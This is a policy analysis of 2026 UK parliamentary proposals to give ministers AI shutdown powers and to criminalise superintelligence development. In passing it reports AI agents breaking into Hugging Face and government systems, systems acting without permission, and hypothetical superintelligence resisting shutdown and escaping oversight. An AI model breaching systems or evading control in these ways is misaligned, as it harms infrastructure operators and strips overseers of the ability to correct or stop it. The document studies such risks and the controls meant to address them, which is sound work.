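By then Lake had evidence Fairfax and Hunt did not have in January. AI companies had admitted that their systems had acted without permission, and AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. A former Anthropic engineer had warned that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence within the decade. Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called "runaway machine intelligence". He also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation.

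His plan combined the campaign statement's call for domestic regulation with a version of Hunt's case for an international agreement. Peers had pursued both aims since January, in oral questions that winter and in Lord Holmes's short debate of 4 June on a cross-sector AI bill, which Parallel Parliament (2026) also covers. In the Commons debate, Lake argued that regulation had fallen behind the technology, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

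When Burnham set out his G20 plans eleven days later, Lake welcomed them and said there was "no time to lose" in agreeing common standards. In the remarks Nation.Cymru quoted, he did not repeat his call for a British law.

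## Attempts to add emergency shutdown powers to a cyber security bill

In the spring of 2026, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, tabled new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have allowed ministers to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. Ben Lake signed it before his November debate and, unlike the debate, it could have changed the law.

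Amending a government bill is the most realistic way for a backbencher to make law, because ministers have already found time for the bill and want it to pass. Ministers introduced this bill in November 2025. A backbencher's own bill would have fallen in May, but ministers carried this one over when the session ended and brought it back on 14 May 2026, the day after the King's Speech that left out the AI bill. It finished in the Commons on 16 June and reached the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

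The drawback of an amendment is that it has to fit the bill, and this bill is about protecting computer systems. It updates regulations from 2018, the UK's only cyber security rules that apply across several sectors. The bill extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' IT, as the minister explained in committee (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*). Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. Regulated organisations would have to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

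Ministers therefore thought of data centres mainly as things to protect. On 20 May, during an exchange about Anthropic's Mythos model, an MP asked Narayan if he would change the bill. Narayan replied that the cyber risks to data centres were a major reason for covering them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Sobel worried instead that the threat might come from an AI system running inside the data centre. A ban on superintelligence would probably have been outside the bill's scope, so he had to present that danger as a cyber security problem.

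### What new clause 12 would have done

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the campaign's work with Sobel on the proposal. By 3 June he had 11 co-sponsors, listed in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Seven were Labour MPs and two Conservatives, including the former science minister George Freeman. The others were Lake and Iqbal Mohamed, the independent who had led the December debate on AI safety.

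The clause would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or only of an AI system running in it. Because the clause provided that regulations "may" confer these powers, ministers could have left them unused even if MPs had passed the clause.

Before giving a direction, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was an "AI security or operational emergency". This had three parts:

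- Something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system.
- An AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether it acted by itself or a person was using it.
- The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

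If a widely used AI agent broke into the control systems of several power companies and threatened a national blackout, the Secretary of State could order the British data centre running the agent to stop it.

Much of the clause was meant to ensure that such an order would work. Data centres used for AI would have needed the right equipment, a secure line to the Secretary of State and regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have had to report on the incident and make fixes before restarting. Failing to meet these requirements would have been a criminal offence. If ministers suspected an offence, the regulations could have let them close the premises or turn off the systems themselves.

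The Secretary of State would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of a direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. A separate report every six months would have had to cover possible causes of AI emergencies, including AI systems that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", among them "systems described as 'superintelligent AI'".

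The clause's wording described a broad class of dangerous systems and included superintelligent ones, without explaining what set them apart. ControlAI presented this as a definition of superintelligence and said it could be the first in any law, but it isn't really a definition. No power in the clause depended on whether a system was superintelligent. But ministers would have had to report to Parliament on superintelligence twice a year, even if they never made the shutdown regulations. That is more than Baroness Lloyd was willing to do in January, when she questioned whether it was achievable.

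The clause also had a large gap, because it covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A developer's unreleased model would not normally have met that test, even if it escaped during training. This was a strange omission, since ControlAI's supporters worry most about losing control of a system while a company is still developing it. The bill's scope may explain the gap, because an unreleased model has no obvious connection with essential services in Britain.

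### The Commons debate

MPs debated new clause 12 on 16 June together with 18 other new clauses, on subjects from food supply to cloud computing (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). Sobel called the power a "big red button" for catastrophes. He argued that shutting down a data centre was such a serious decision that it should belong to a minister whose first concern was national security and the public interest.

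He gave the example of a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, an NHS supplier, which disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. He said the risks had grown since then because models such as Mythos could hack autonomously. He expected compliance to cost very little and thought a single major attack could cost far more.

Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, made the argument about superintelligence more directly. She said such systems could begin acting outside human control, and that "we must be able to switch off those systems". She compared AI with social media, which the government had just announced it would ban for under-16s. Ward thought the difficulty of enforcing that ban showed what happens when politicians regulate a decade too late.

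Ward also said that the Trump administration had, in the past week, barred people outside the United States from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. She meant that even a government hostile to regulation was frightened. But the example also shows that the US government already has a more effective power to shut off most of the leading models than Sobel could give a British minister.

Luke Myer, a third Labour MP, also supported last-resort powers. Neither the Conservative nor the Liberal Democrat front bench mentioned them. Sobel hoped that Narayan might add new clause 12 to the bill but said, "I will not be pushing it to a vote" (Hansard, 2026), so the Commons debated the clause without deciding on it.

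MPs did vote on three other proposals that day, and the government won each time (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology | 77 | 255 |
| A register of foreign powers that threaten UK cyber security | 151 | 258 |
| No sharing of data with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial | 162 | 246 |

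All three had the support of an opposition front bench. Sobel had no such support, so he would almost certainly have lost more heavily, and his Labour supporters would have had to vote against their own government. Not forcing a division was sensible for someone hoping for a concession, but it means there is no record of how many MPs would have voted for a shutdown power.

He did not get the concession. Sobel interrupted Narayan to ask him to meet Sobel and Ward about the clause. Narayan then took a question from another Labour MP and answered that question but not Sobel's. On 14 July, Narayan wrote to MPs about points from the debate. UK Parliament lists the letter's subjects as food and internet-connected components, and does not mention shutdown powers.

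### The powers ministers preferred

Narayan said he recognised Sobel's concerns but that the bill already dealt with them. The bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to a regulated organisation if an actual or threatened compromise of its systems created a risk to national security. A direction could require the organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Narayan described these powers as a backstop that ministers could use quickly and proportionately.

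This was a reasonable answer. Data centres would themselves become regulated organisations, so a minister could give them directions. Ministers could also act on the threat of a compromise, whereas Sobel's new clause 12 required one to have happened already, which might be too late with a fast-moving system.

Narayan did not say whether a direction could close an entire data centre, and he did not mention preparing for a shutdown. Preparation was probably the best part of Sobel's proposal. An order to isolate a model achieves little if the operator does not know where every copy is running, or which other services will fail when the model stops. Operators could find that out in an exercise. Ministers could have adopted the preparation part of the clause without giving themselves any new shutdown power.

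Sobel's clause was also more open. In committee that February, the minister assured an MP that somebody in Parliament would be able to scrutinise even directions that ministers had redacted. But his letter of 19 February said that copies would go to Parliament by default, and that ministers could use other forms of scrutiny when national security prevented this (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Since all these directions concern national security, the exception could easily become normal practice. New clause 12 had no exception, so a report published within a week might reveal to attackers a weakness that nobody had fixed yet.

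In the Lords, Baroness Lloyd tabled government amendments that would add a further power, to issue "vendor-related directions" (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). Ministers could order an organisation to disable, remove or stop using a supplier's product if using it could create a national security risk. The power would cover suppliers anywhere in the world.

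| | New clause 12 | Directions already in the bill | Vendor-related directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would mainly receive the order | Data centre operators | Regulated organisations | Organisations that ministers specify, such as providers of essential services |
| What would justify it | A compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk | A compromise, or the threat of one, that puts national security at risk | A national security risk from a supplier's goods or services |
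| What it could require | Shutting down a data centre or AI system | For example, isolating an AI model | Disabling or no longer using a product |
| How open it would be | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate | Copy to Parliament by default, with exceptions | Ministers could order the recipient to keep it secret |

Lloyd's clauses on these directions do not mention AI, but an AI model that a power company rents from an American developer would plainly count as a service. A minister could therefore tell the company to stop using the model. Such a direction would apply even to models running abroad, which Sobel's clause could not cover, but it would not stop the developer from running the model for everyone else.

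This was probably not much of a concession to Sobel. Several MPs in the June debate had been much more worried about Chinese-made components that a hostile state could disable remotely, in devices from smart meters to buses. The chair of the Commons science committee was among those who raised this problem, and vendor-related directions would suit it very well. Ministers may simply have found that the power would also work for AI.

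Narayan had rejected the amendments on those components partly because the bill was "intentionally technology and incident-agnostic". That reason would have applied equally to a clause on AI until October, when the government proposed one itself.

### The July break-in and the Lords amendment

By the time peers examined the bill in detail in September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a small-scale case of the loss of control that Ward had warned about. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had argued in January for controls on developers, proposed emergency powers that would give ministers an AI "kill switch" and let them shut down data centres when national security was under threat. He called this a "vital safety net" for stopping a "runaway system" before it compromised critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem'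 with national security*.

The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to take runaway systems seriously, but it does little to support the power Sobel had drafted. The clause covered only systems available to the public or to essential services, and the agents were still in a test. Hugging Face does not provide an essential service in Britain, and the attack did not threaten a catastrophe. OpenAI was also presumably running the agents on servers outside Britain. A British minister with Sobel's powers would almost certainly have had no legal grounds to act and no servers in Britain to shut down.

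A duty on developers to test and contain their agents would have been more relevant. The Lords list shows that Clement-Jones had also proposed something similar, a new clause giving AISI powers over standards, inspection and enforcement. Inspectors with a right of entry might notice weak containment before an agent escapes, whereas a kill switch only helps afterwards.

Clement-Jones was asking for these powers while trying to limit others. A Lords committee that examines the powers bills give to ministers had criticised parts of the cyber bill, and he tabled amendments to remove some of them. One would have stopped ministers from rewriting the act's consultation requirements by regulation. Another would have required at least eight weeks' public consultation before any direction to a whole class of organisations, except in urgent cases. Someone can consistently want a strong emergency power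 and tight rules for everything else. Still, peers who disliked giving ministers broad powers by regulation had an obvious reason to object to new clause 12, which would have left most of the details to regulations.

It is unclear whether Clement-Jones's shutdown amendment reached a vote. Peers considered the bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September, so he could have forced a vote only at a later stage, such as report. Narayan's reply to Sobel in June therefore remains the government's fullest case against a shutdown power.

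There is no sign that ministers accepted either version. Their October clause on AI-related incidents moved some way towards a more modest proposal from the June debate, amendment 6, under which AISI would have received technical information about incidents involving AI within 72 hours. MPs did not vote on amendment 6 either. Ministers seem to have found it much easier to collect information about AI emergencies than to take powers to end them. The bill had still not become law at the end of November.

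### Would a shutdown power be safe?

Supporters want an elected minister, answerable to Parliament and the courts, to make the final decision in an emergency. Otherwise the company decides, and it loses money for every hour its system is off and may be slow to admit that it has lost control. Sobel pointed to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which already gives ministers sweeping powers in extreme emergencies.

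That act has stronger safeguards than his clause. Emergency regulations under it lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament, unless both Houses approve them. New clause 12 would have given Parliament a report and a debate but no vote, and it set no time limit on a shutdown. Sobel told MPs that any operator who received a direction could immediately go to the High Court. His text gave that right only when ministers went on to take enforcement action, such as closing the premises. An operator could probably have challenged the original direction through ordinary judicial review, but that is weaker protection than he described.

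The threshold was also lower than Sobel and Ward suggested. Both said that the definition of catastrophic risk matched the most serious level in the national risk register, the government's list of major threats to the country, but the clause did not mention the register. A reasonable likelihood of "contributing to" large-scale disruption of essential services would have been enough, so a minister might have argued that an attack like the one on Synnovis qualified.

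Misuse is a fair but limited concern. The clause defined AI broadly enough to cover the software that chooses posts for a social media feed, so a government that wanted to silence a platform during riots might have been tempted to use the power. But it would first have needed grounds to believe that the AI had contributed to a compromise of computer systems, and harmful posts alone would not have met that condition.

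The clause's broad definitions would also have made it more expensive. Sobel said it would affect a handful of data centres, some of which already had the necessary equipment. But the requirements applied to any data centre used to train, deploy or run AI, and most large commercial ones now run some AI software. Government lawyers could have fixed these and other drafting faults if ministers had wanted the power.

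The damage from using the shutdown power would be much harder to avoid. One data centre can serve thousands of organisations, and Amazon and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of the UK's public cloud market, Dame Chi Onwurah told MPs, citing the competition regulator. If a minister closed a site to stop a dangerous model, hospitals and banks using the same site might also lose their systems. Cloud companies can move customers to another site when one fails, but the same process might restart the AI there. Ministers should therefore usually try shutting down the AI system alone first. New clause 12 allowed this but did not require it.

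A secure line for shutdown orders would also become a target for attackers, who might use a convincing false order to get operators to take large parts of the economy offline. Sobel's exercises would have helped operators learn to check that an order was real, but the system itself would have created the risk.

The most serious limitation of the shutdown powers is that they would not reach models running abroad. ITPro reported the objection that a kill switch solves only half the problem while British firms depend on foreign technology. If Narayan is right that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, the first system that needs shutting down will almost certainly be abroad. A minister could close the British data centres that offer it to customers, but the developer could keep running it in Texas, for example.

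British data centres may matter more in future, though, because the government is trying to attract AI companies to build in the UK. Operators can install shutdown equipment more cheaply during construction than afterwards. Even now, a British site might be running the copy of a model that is carrying out an attack, and stopping that copy could save lives. A narrower version of new clause 12, limited to the largest AI data centres and subject to a vote in Parliament within a week, would therefore be worth having. It would do very little about the danger Ward described, a superintelligent system beyond human control, unless the countries where companies build such systems had their own switches and were willing to use them.

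## The private member's bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel accepted that a shutdown power had limits. In the PoliticsHome article urging peers to revive his amendment, he wrote that the deeper problem was what to do about AI systems more capable than the engineers and security services trying to contain them. To address this, he introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the UK, with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

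ControlAI drafted the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. The campaign group published the bill's text the day before Sobel's speech, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

### From Sobel's speech to 13 November

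Sobel brought his motion under the ten minute rule (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). "No company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control," he told MPs, as Pinsent Masons reported. He said AI in general promised vast benefits, but superintelligence would be an entity in its own right, able to improve and copy itself and to resist being shut down. If a company built it in Britain, he warned, it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize critical infrastructure. He urged MPs to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

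This argument is narrower than the campaign statement's warning about human extinction, and probably better suited to the Commons, because an MP who doubts that AI will kill everyone can still object to an uncontrolled system in a British data centre. But a superintelligence in Texas could attack British infrastructure over the internet just as easily, so the argument supports a treaty at least as strongly as it supports a British ban.

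Sobel also argued against waiting. "This is the least powerful or autonomous that AI systems will ever be," he said, according to Mondaq (2026). Over the summer, he had said that Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientific officer, thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet, and that the world should try hard to achieve this. "Yet" implies a pause, but ControlAI's draft has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the ban if scientists learn to control such systems. Lord Hunt's moratorium, which would last until scientists agreed that work could proceed safely, is closer to Irving's plan.

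Pinsent Masons and Mondaq both quote Sobel's speech, but neither mentions a speech against the bill or names its other sponsors. The House must have given him leave to introduce it, because the bill was then listed for second reading on 13 November.

In late October, UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed Sobel's bill twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. Thirteen of the 28, including five of those ahead of Sobel's, belonged to Sir Christopher Chope, the Conservative MP for Christchurch, who had blocked the upskirting bill in 2018. Only the first bill was guaranteed a debate, so MPs almost certainly did not debate Sobel's.

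Bills this low on the list usually get a few seconds of Commons time. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records a typical end to a Friday, when MPs called out "Object" to one bill after another, postponing each to a later date. One of them, on safety in multi-storey car parks, moved from July to September 2025. A bill with the same title was 25th on the list for 13 November 2026, so its sponsor presumably had to start again in the new session.

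There is no sign that Sobel's bill did any better. In December 2026 it was most likely still waiting for a second reading, and a new date would not improve its chances. Unless the government changes its mind, the bill will fall when the session ends.

Parliament does not seem to have printed a text either. According to Stan, the official title is the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. ControlAI had a full text by May, titled the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and both versions have the same central purpose of prohibiting the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Press reports in September quoted the bill's definition with "capability" where the May text has "capabilities", so the campaign may have revised the draft over the summer and corrected some of its mistakes. The May text is still the best guide to what Sobel was proposing.

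### A definition based on harm

The draft defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the British state rather than by how intelligent it is. Under section 3, an AI system qualifies if it could do "serious damage" to UK security through its ability to overpower, replace, "circumvent" or otherwise defeat the "relevant human authorities". These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

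ControlAI's test avoids the argument over how to define human-level AI that Viscount Camrose and Lord Tarassenko raised in January. Under the test, AlphaFold would remain legal however good it became at predicting protein shapes, because it cannot defeat the army or the police.

Under the draft, a specialised hacking system that could disable military and police networks would count as superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else. It would count even if a person directed every move, because section 3 does not require the system to act on its own. The draft therefore covers some systems that few people would call superintelligent, though a government might have good reason to ban those too.

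The American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled two weeks later uses a more familiar definition. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause all development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. ControlAI's draft has no general pause, although its rules on the steps leading to superintelligence could stop a good deal of work.

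### The precursors

Most of the draft deals with "precursors", the things a developer would need or produce while building a superintelligent system, because a court cannot examine such a system before it exists.

Precursor resources are measurable inputs. The Home Secretary, who would run the whole scheme, would have to list computing capacity on chips made mainly for AI as one of them, and could add others later.

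Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. ControlAI lists four: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it independently. A system can still meet this test when a person is involved, if the person's role is nominal, consists of following the system's instructions, or is otherwise too small to give them real control.

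The third category, precursor accelerants, covers research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The draft names only one, automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do much of the designing, training and testing of other AI systems. This is the route to runaway self-improvement that Lord Strasburger warned peers about in January.

### Crimes and penalties

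| Conduct | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or helping to, intentionally or recklessly (section 7) | Life imprisonment | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence (section 9) | Life imprisonment | The same |
| Pursuing a precursor accelerant (section 14) | Life imprisonment | The same |
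| Ignoring required precautions (section 13) | A fine that ministers would set | A fine that ministers would set, partly as a share of turnover |
| Concealing information, obstructing inspectors or disobeying a direction (sections 19 and 30) | Two years in prison, a fine or both | A fine |

The maximum company fine is the same as in the Online Safety Act, but the prison sentences are much longer than in most technology law. The maximum prison sentence in the American bill is 20 years. A British court would also have to confiscate and destroy anything the offender had used or produced in developing superintelligence, including trained models and computer hardware, unless investigators needed it.

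Section 8 sets a fairly low bar for recklessness. A developer would be reckless if there was a substantial risk that its work could help to create superintelligence, and it either failed to consider that risk properly or carried on when a reasonable developer would have stopped. English criminal law normally requires a defendant to have known about a risk to be reckless, but under the draft, failing to think about it could be enough. Gross negligence manslaughter is a precedent for such severity, since it also carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for a failure of care, but it requires a death.

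The court would have to presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. It would also have to disregard precautions meant to manage superintelligence rather than prevent it, so a laboratory could not escape conviction by showing that it had built a very secure container, though this might reduce the sentence. The rule makes sense if Sobel is right that nobody can contain such a system, but if he is wrong, it removes a reason for developers to invest in containment.

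Section 13 would affect ordinary development much more often. The Home Secretary would have to require precautions against improving the four skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding dangerous behaviour during training. Developers would also have to watch for harmless abilities that carry over into dangerous ones. Programming, one of the main things customers pay for, is the obvious example, because a model that gets better at finding faults in software also gets better at exploiting them.

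Before making these rules, the Home Secretary would have to publish an assessment setting out the threats the rules address, the evidence that they would work and the reasons for thinking they go no further than necessary. The minister would then have to review the assessment at least every six months. Ministers do not usually have to give Parliament this much explanation for technical regulations. Yet the regulations would take effect unless either House rejected them, so Parliament might never debate the most important rules.

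### Chips, inspectors and emergency directions

Section 12 would give companies that supply computing power duties similar to those banks have under money-laundering law. The Home Secretary could designate the biggest suppliers. Each would have to record who its customers were, how much capacity they used and, as far as it knew, what they used it for. It would also have to report its total capacity and its largest customers' shares of it. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to tell the government if it suspected that a customer was using its chips to commit an offence under the act.

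This would give the government its first full record of who was training large models in Britain, and it would not depend on agreement about superintelligence. But it would be more burdensome than necessary. The reports cover only customers above a size set by ministers, while the supplier's register would cover every customer, including a student who rented one chip for an afternoon.

Section 25 would create inspectors with the right to enter business premises, examine records and test AI systems. Inspectors could bar the company from watching a test or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the next test. The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority. The draft does not name AISI, but AISI would be the natural choice, although it has never had powers like these. It would first need to become a public authority, because it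 is still part of a government department.

The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop. Section 29 would allow an emergency direction even if the company had broken no rule, provided the Home Secretary reasonably believed that a precursor skill was nearing a level that threatened UK security. The direction could last up to six months, and renewing it would require a statement to Parliament. Unlike Sobel's new clause 12, this power would cover a model still in development. A suspension notice under section 26 would require a suspected or likely breach, but would have no maximum length and involve no report to Parliament. The draft gives companies no right of appeal against either measure, so they would have to seek judicial review.

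Section 32 would require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement to ban superintelligence everywhere. The government would only have to seek an agreement, so it would not be in breach if the United States or China refused. It would also have to hold at least one ministerial meeting with other countries every six months and report to Parliament each year. The draft names the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as partners, but not China, without which a worldwide ban would have little effect. It is also odd to give the job to the Home Secretary instead of the Foreign Secretary.

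### A London laboratory under the draft

Suppose a laboratory in London asks an AI agent to find a cheaper way to train its next model. The agent chooses the experiments, rewrites the training method, starts each run itself and uses the results to plan the next one. Researchers read the agent's report every Friday.

Under section 6, this is probably automated AI research and development, because the agent is designing and training AI systems with what the draft calls "material autonomy". An agent has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Reading a report afterwards does not count as approval.

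Section 14 makes it an offence to do such work intentionally. The prosecution would have to prove that the laboratory meant to use the agent in this way, but not that it wanted to build superintelligence or was close to doing so.

Section 18 then applies the penalties in section 17. If the laboratory had a worldwide turnover of £20 billion in the previous business year, the maximum fine would be 10% of that, or £2 billion, since this exceeds the £18 million alternative. If the offence continued, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. On a daily turnover of about £55 million, that would be up to £2.7 million a day, or £1 billion over a year.

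Individuals could go to prison for life. Section 22 treats anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or takes part in it, as having committed it too. Their defence would have to show that they did not intend to do such work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who maintained the agent and knew how it worked would have no defence and would be guilty of the offence. However, a judge would have to take seniority and control into account, so the engineer would be very unlikely to get a sentence anywhere near life.

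The laboratory could easily stay within section 14 by having a researcher approve the agent's plan before each stage. The draft does not define a "material" stage or specify how carefully the researcher must review the plan. Its rules on precursor skills disregard nominal human involvement, but the rule on automated research has no such wording. A researcher who approved every plan without reading it might therefore keep the company within the law. That would be a serious loophole in the part of the bill aimed at the fastest route to superintelligence, though ControlAI could close it by copying a few words from section 5.

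The example is close to work already under way. AISI told Burnham in November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this work runs without approval at each stage, and therefore how much would be illegal. Although the bill is presented as a ban on a technology that does not exist, it would first restrict how companies develop current AI.

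The act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but section 14 would have no effect until the Home Secretary made regulations specifying automated research as an accelerant. The draft requires those regulations but sets no deadline, so a reluctant minister could delay the most immediate part of the ban.

### Vague terms and wide offences

Narayan said in December 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament. ControlAI's definition reduces the uncertainty about what the word means, but it would still be hard to tell whether a particular system meets it. Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the armed forces by letting it try, so experts would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, and two careful experts could disagree about the same model.

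Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that the American bill would ban traits that, according to its sponsors, AI already in use has. Critics could make a similar argument about the British draft. AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States by the autumn, and a prosecutor might argue that an agent able to do the same in Britain could "circumvent" the authorities and cause serious damage. The argument would probably fail, because breaking into one department's computers falls far short of making the state ineffective. But the penalty is life imprisonment, so a company would not want to risk a conviction.

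Supporters can fairly reply that criminal law already contains many terms like "serious damage", and that the draft lets ministers set tests and thresholds for the precursor skills. These points also mean that most of the legal risk would come from the precursors, where the draft is too broad.

Suppose a trading firm improves an AI system that invests money without anyone approving each trade. The system can acquire financial assets independently, so the firm may have materially improved a precursor skill. Under section 7, work designed to do that counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and having another purpose is no defence. On a literal reading, the firm's managers could face the same maximum sentence as someone who built a superintelligent weapon.

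Section 14 might also cover a doctoral student who leaves a program running over a weekend to search for better training methods, because the offence has no minimum amount of computing power. It might also cover a chip designer, because the draft lists using AI to optimise the layout of AI chips as automated research. A court might decide that such modest work did not bring superintelligence significantly closer, and prosecutors would be unlikely to charge the student. But Parliament should not make harmless research a serious crime and rely on prosecutors to ignore it.

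The government could also object that the main offences bind the Crown and that the draft has no exemption for national security or safety testing. An intelligence agency that trained an agent to break into an enemy's networks would be improving a precursor skill. So might AISI researchers who adjusted a model to find out how dangerous it could become. ControlAI has good reason to include the state in the ban, because a superintelligence that nobody can control is no safer in a government's hands. But that does not justify threatening safety testers with prosecution, and a licensing system for them would be a sensible addition.

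A threshold for computing power would solve much of the remaining problem. The draft already defines computing power and could limit the accelerant offence to projects that use a great deal of it. The threshold would be a rough measure, and companies might eventually make dangerous progress below it, but it would protect students and most small firms.

### Mistakes in the text

ControlAI's draft also has errors that a court or a parliamentary committee would notice. Section 18 sets the penalty for an offence under "section 14(1)", but section 14 has no subsections. A worse error is in section 20, which sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection contains the Home Secretary's duty to review the assessment of precautions. The reference should presumably be to the offence in section 13(9).

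The error in section 18 would make little difference, because section 7 already treats work on an accelerant as helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors could charge the London laboratory under section 7 and rely directly on the penalties in section 17. The error in section 20 could leave the offence of ignoring the required precautions with no usable punishment, because no other section sets a penalty for it. Judges can correct an obvious drafting error, but they are cautious about doing so in criminal law.

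Three cross-references in section 6 point to the wrong subsection, apparently because what should have been subsection (2) was formatted as paragraph (c) of subsection (1), which shifted every later number by one. Section 34 also refers to section 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", but the definition is in section 35.

The bill's timetable also creates a policy problem. The offences would start three months after Royal Assent, but the government would have six months to set up protection for whistleblowers and for companies that report their own accidents. For up to three months, a laboratory that discovered an alarming new capability in its model could risk prosecution by telling anyone, which would give it a reason to keep quiet when the government most needed to know.

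Mistakes like these are not unusual in a bill that campaigners wrote. Government lawyers would redraft any bill that ministers adopted, so the mistakes are not an argument against a ban, but they do make it less plausible that Parliament could pass ControlAI's text unchanged.

### Work abroad and lost benefits

The draft covers an activity only if a substantial part of it takes place in the UK. If the London laboratory moved its servers to Texas but its researchers kept running the experiments from London, the draft would still apply. Section 38 would also cover an American parent company that directed or materially influenced the work. This matters because the fine depends on the convicted company's turnover, and a British subsidiary may earn far less than its parent. But if the parent moved the researchers abroad as well, and nobody in Britain had a substantial role, the same work would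 be legal.

This is the strongest practical objection to a ban in Britain alone. The people most at risk of prosecution would be among those who could most easily move abroad, because other countries would welcome them. Britain would lose taxes, expertise and some of its influence over AI companies, while the work that Sobel fears continued elsewhere. ControlAI, however, intends the ban as a first step towards a treaty, and Sobel told PoliticsHome that Britain was well placed to lead because it had hosted the first global AI safety summit and set up AISI. A country can also argue more convincingly for a prohibition if it has accepted one itself.

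That might persuade countries such as Canada or Ireland, which already want mandatory testing. It is less likely to persuade the two countries that matter most. The United States has most of the leading developers, and Congress is unlikely to pass the Sanders bill while Republicans control it. ControlAI could reduce the disadvantage to Britain by delaying the development offences until a few major countries had passed similar laws. This conflicts with Sobel's sovereignty argument, because he does not want superintelligence in Britain whatever other countries do. But the government could still use the inspections and computing records straight away.

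Ministers also worry about losing the benefits of AI. Lord Leong had already told peers in February that new laws must not stifle innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). Sobel and ControlAI reply that specialised AI can provide the benefits for science and medicine without superintelligence. The draft does not fully protect those benefits, because it has no exemption for specialised systems. An AI system that designs drugs without supervision might also become better at designing poisons, which would count as a precursor skill.

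Two provisions would limit the damage. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk that its work would improve a precursor skill, and ministers would have to justify any restriction before imposing it. A company building a tool to read medical scans would probably notice little change. The bill would affect general-purpose models much more, because their programming and research abilities are both their main commercial attraction and the most likely source of dangerous skills. The damage from a ban therefore depends on how far specialised AI can replace these models, which nobody yet knows.

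### The government's response

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers did not think the bill was the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks. They did not change their position after more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham that Friday in support of the bill.

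The same day, the government rejected the Lords proposal for a kill switch. A spokesperson said that if Britain blocked access to AI models, people could still build or misuse them abroad, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The spokesperson added that companies had a clear responsibility to develop their products safely and that AISI would continue to study the risks. Officials said any further intervention would have to be targeted and proportionate.

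The point about other countries also applies to the ban. It is a good reason to doubt that Britain could make itself safe alone, and a reason to seek an international ban, as section 32 would require. The government has not said publicly why it objects to that section, which would not restrict any British company. One likely reason is that ministers do not want Parliament to choose their negotiating position, especially one the Trump administration would dislike.

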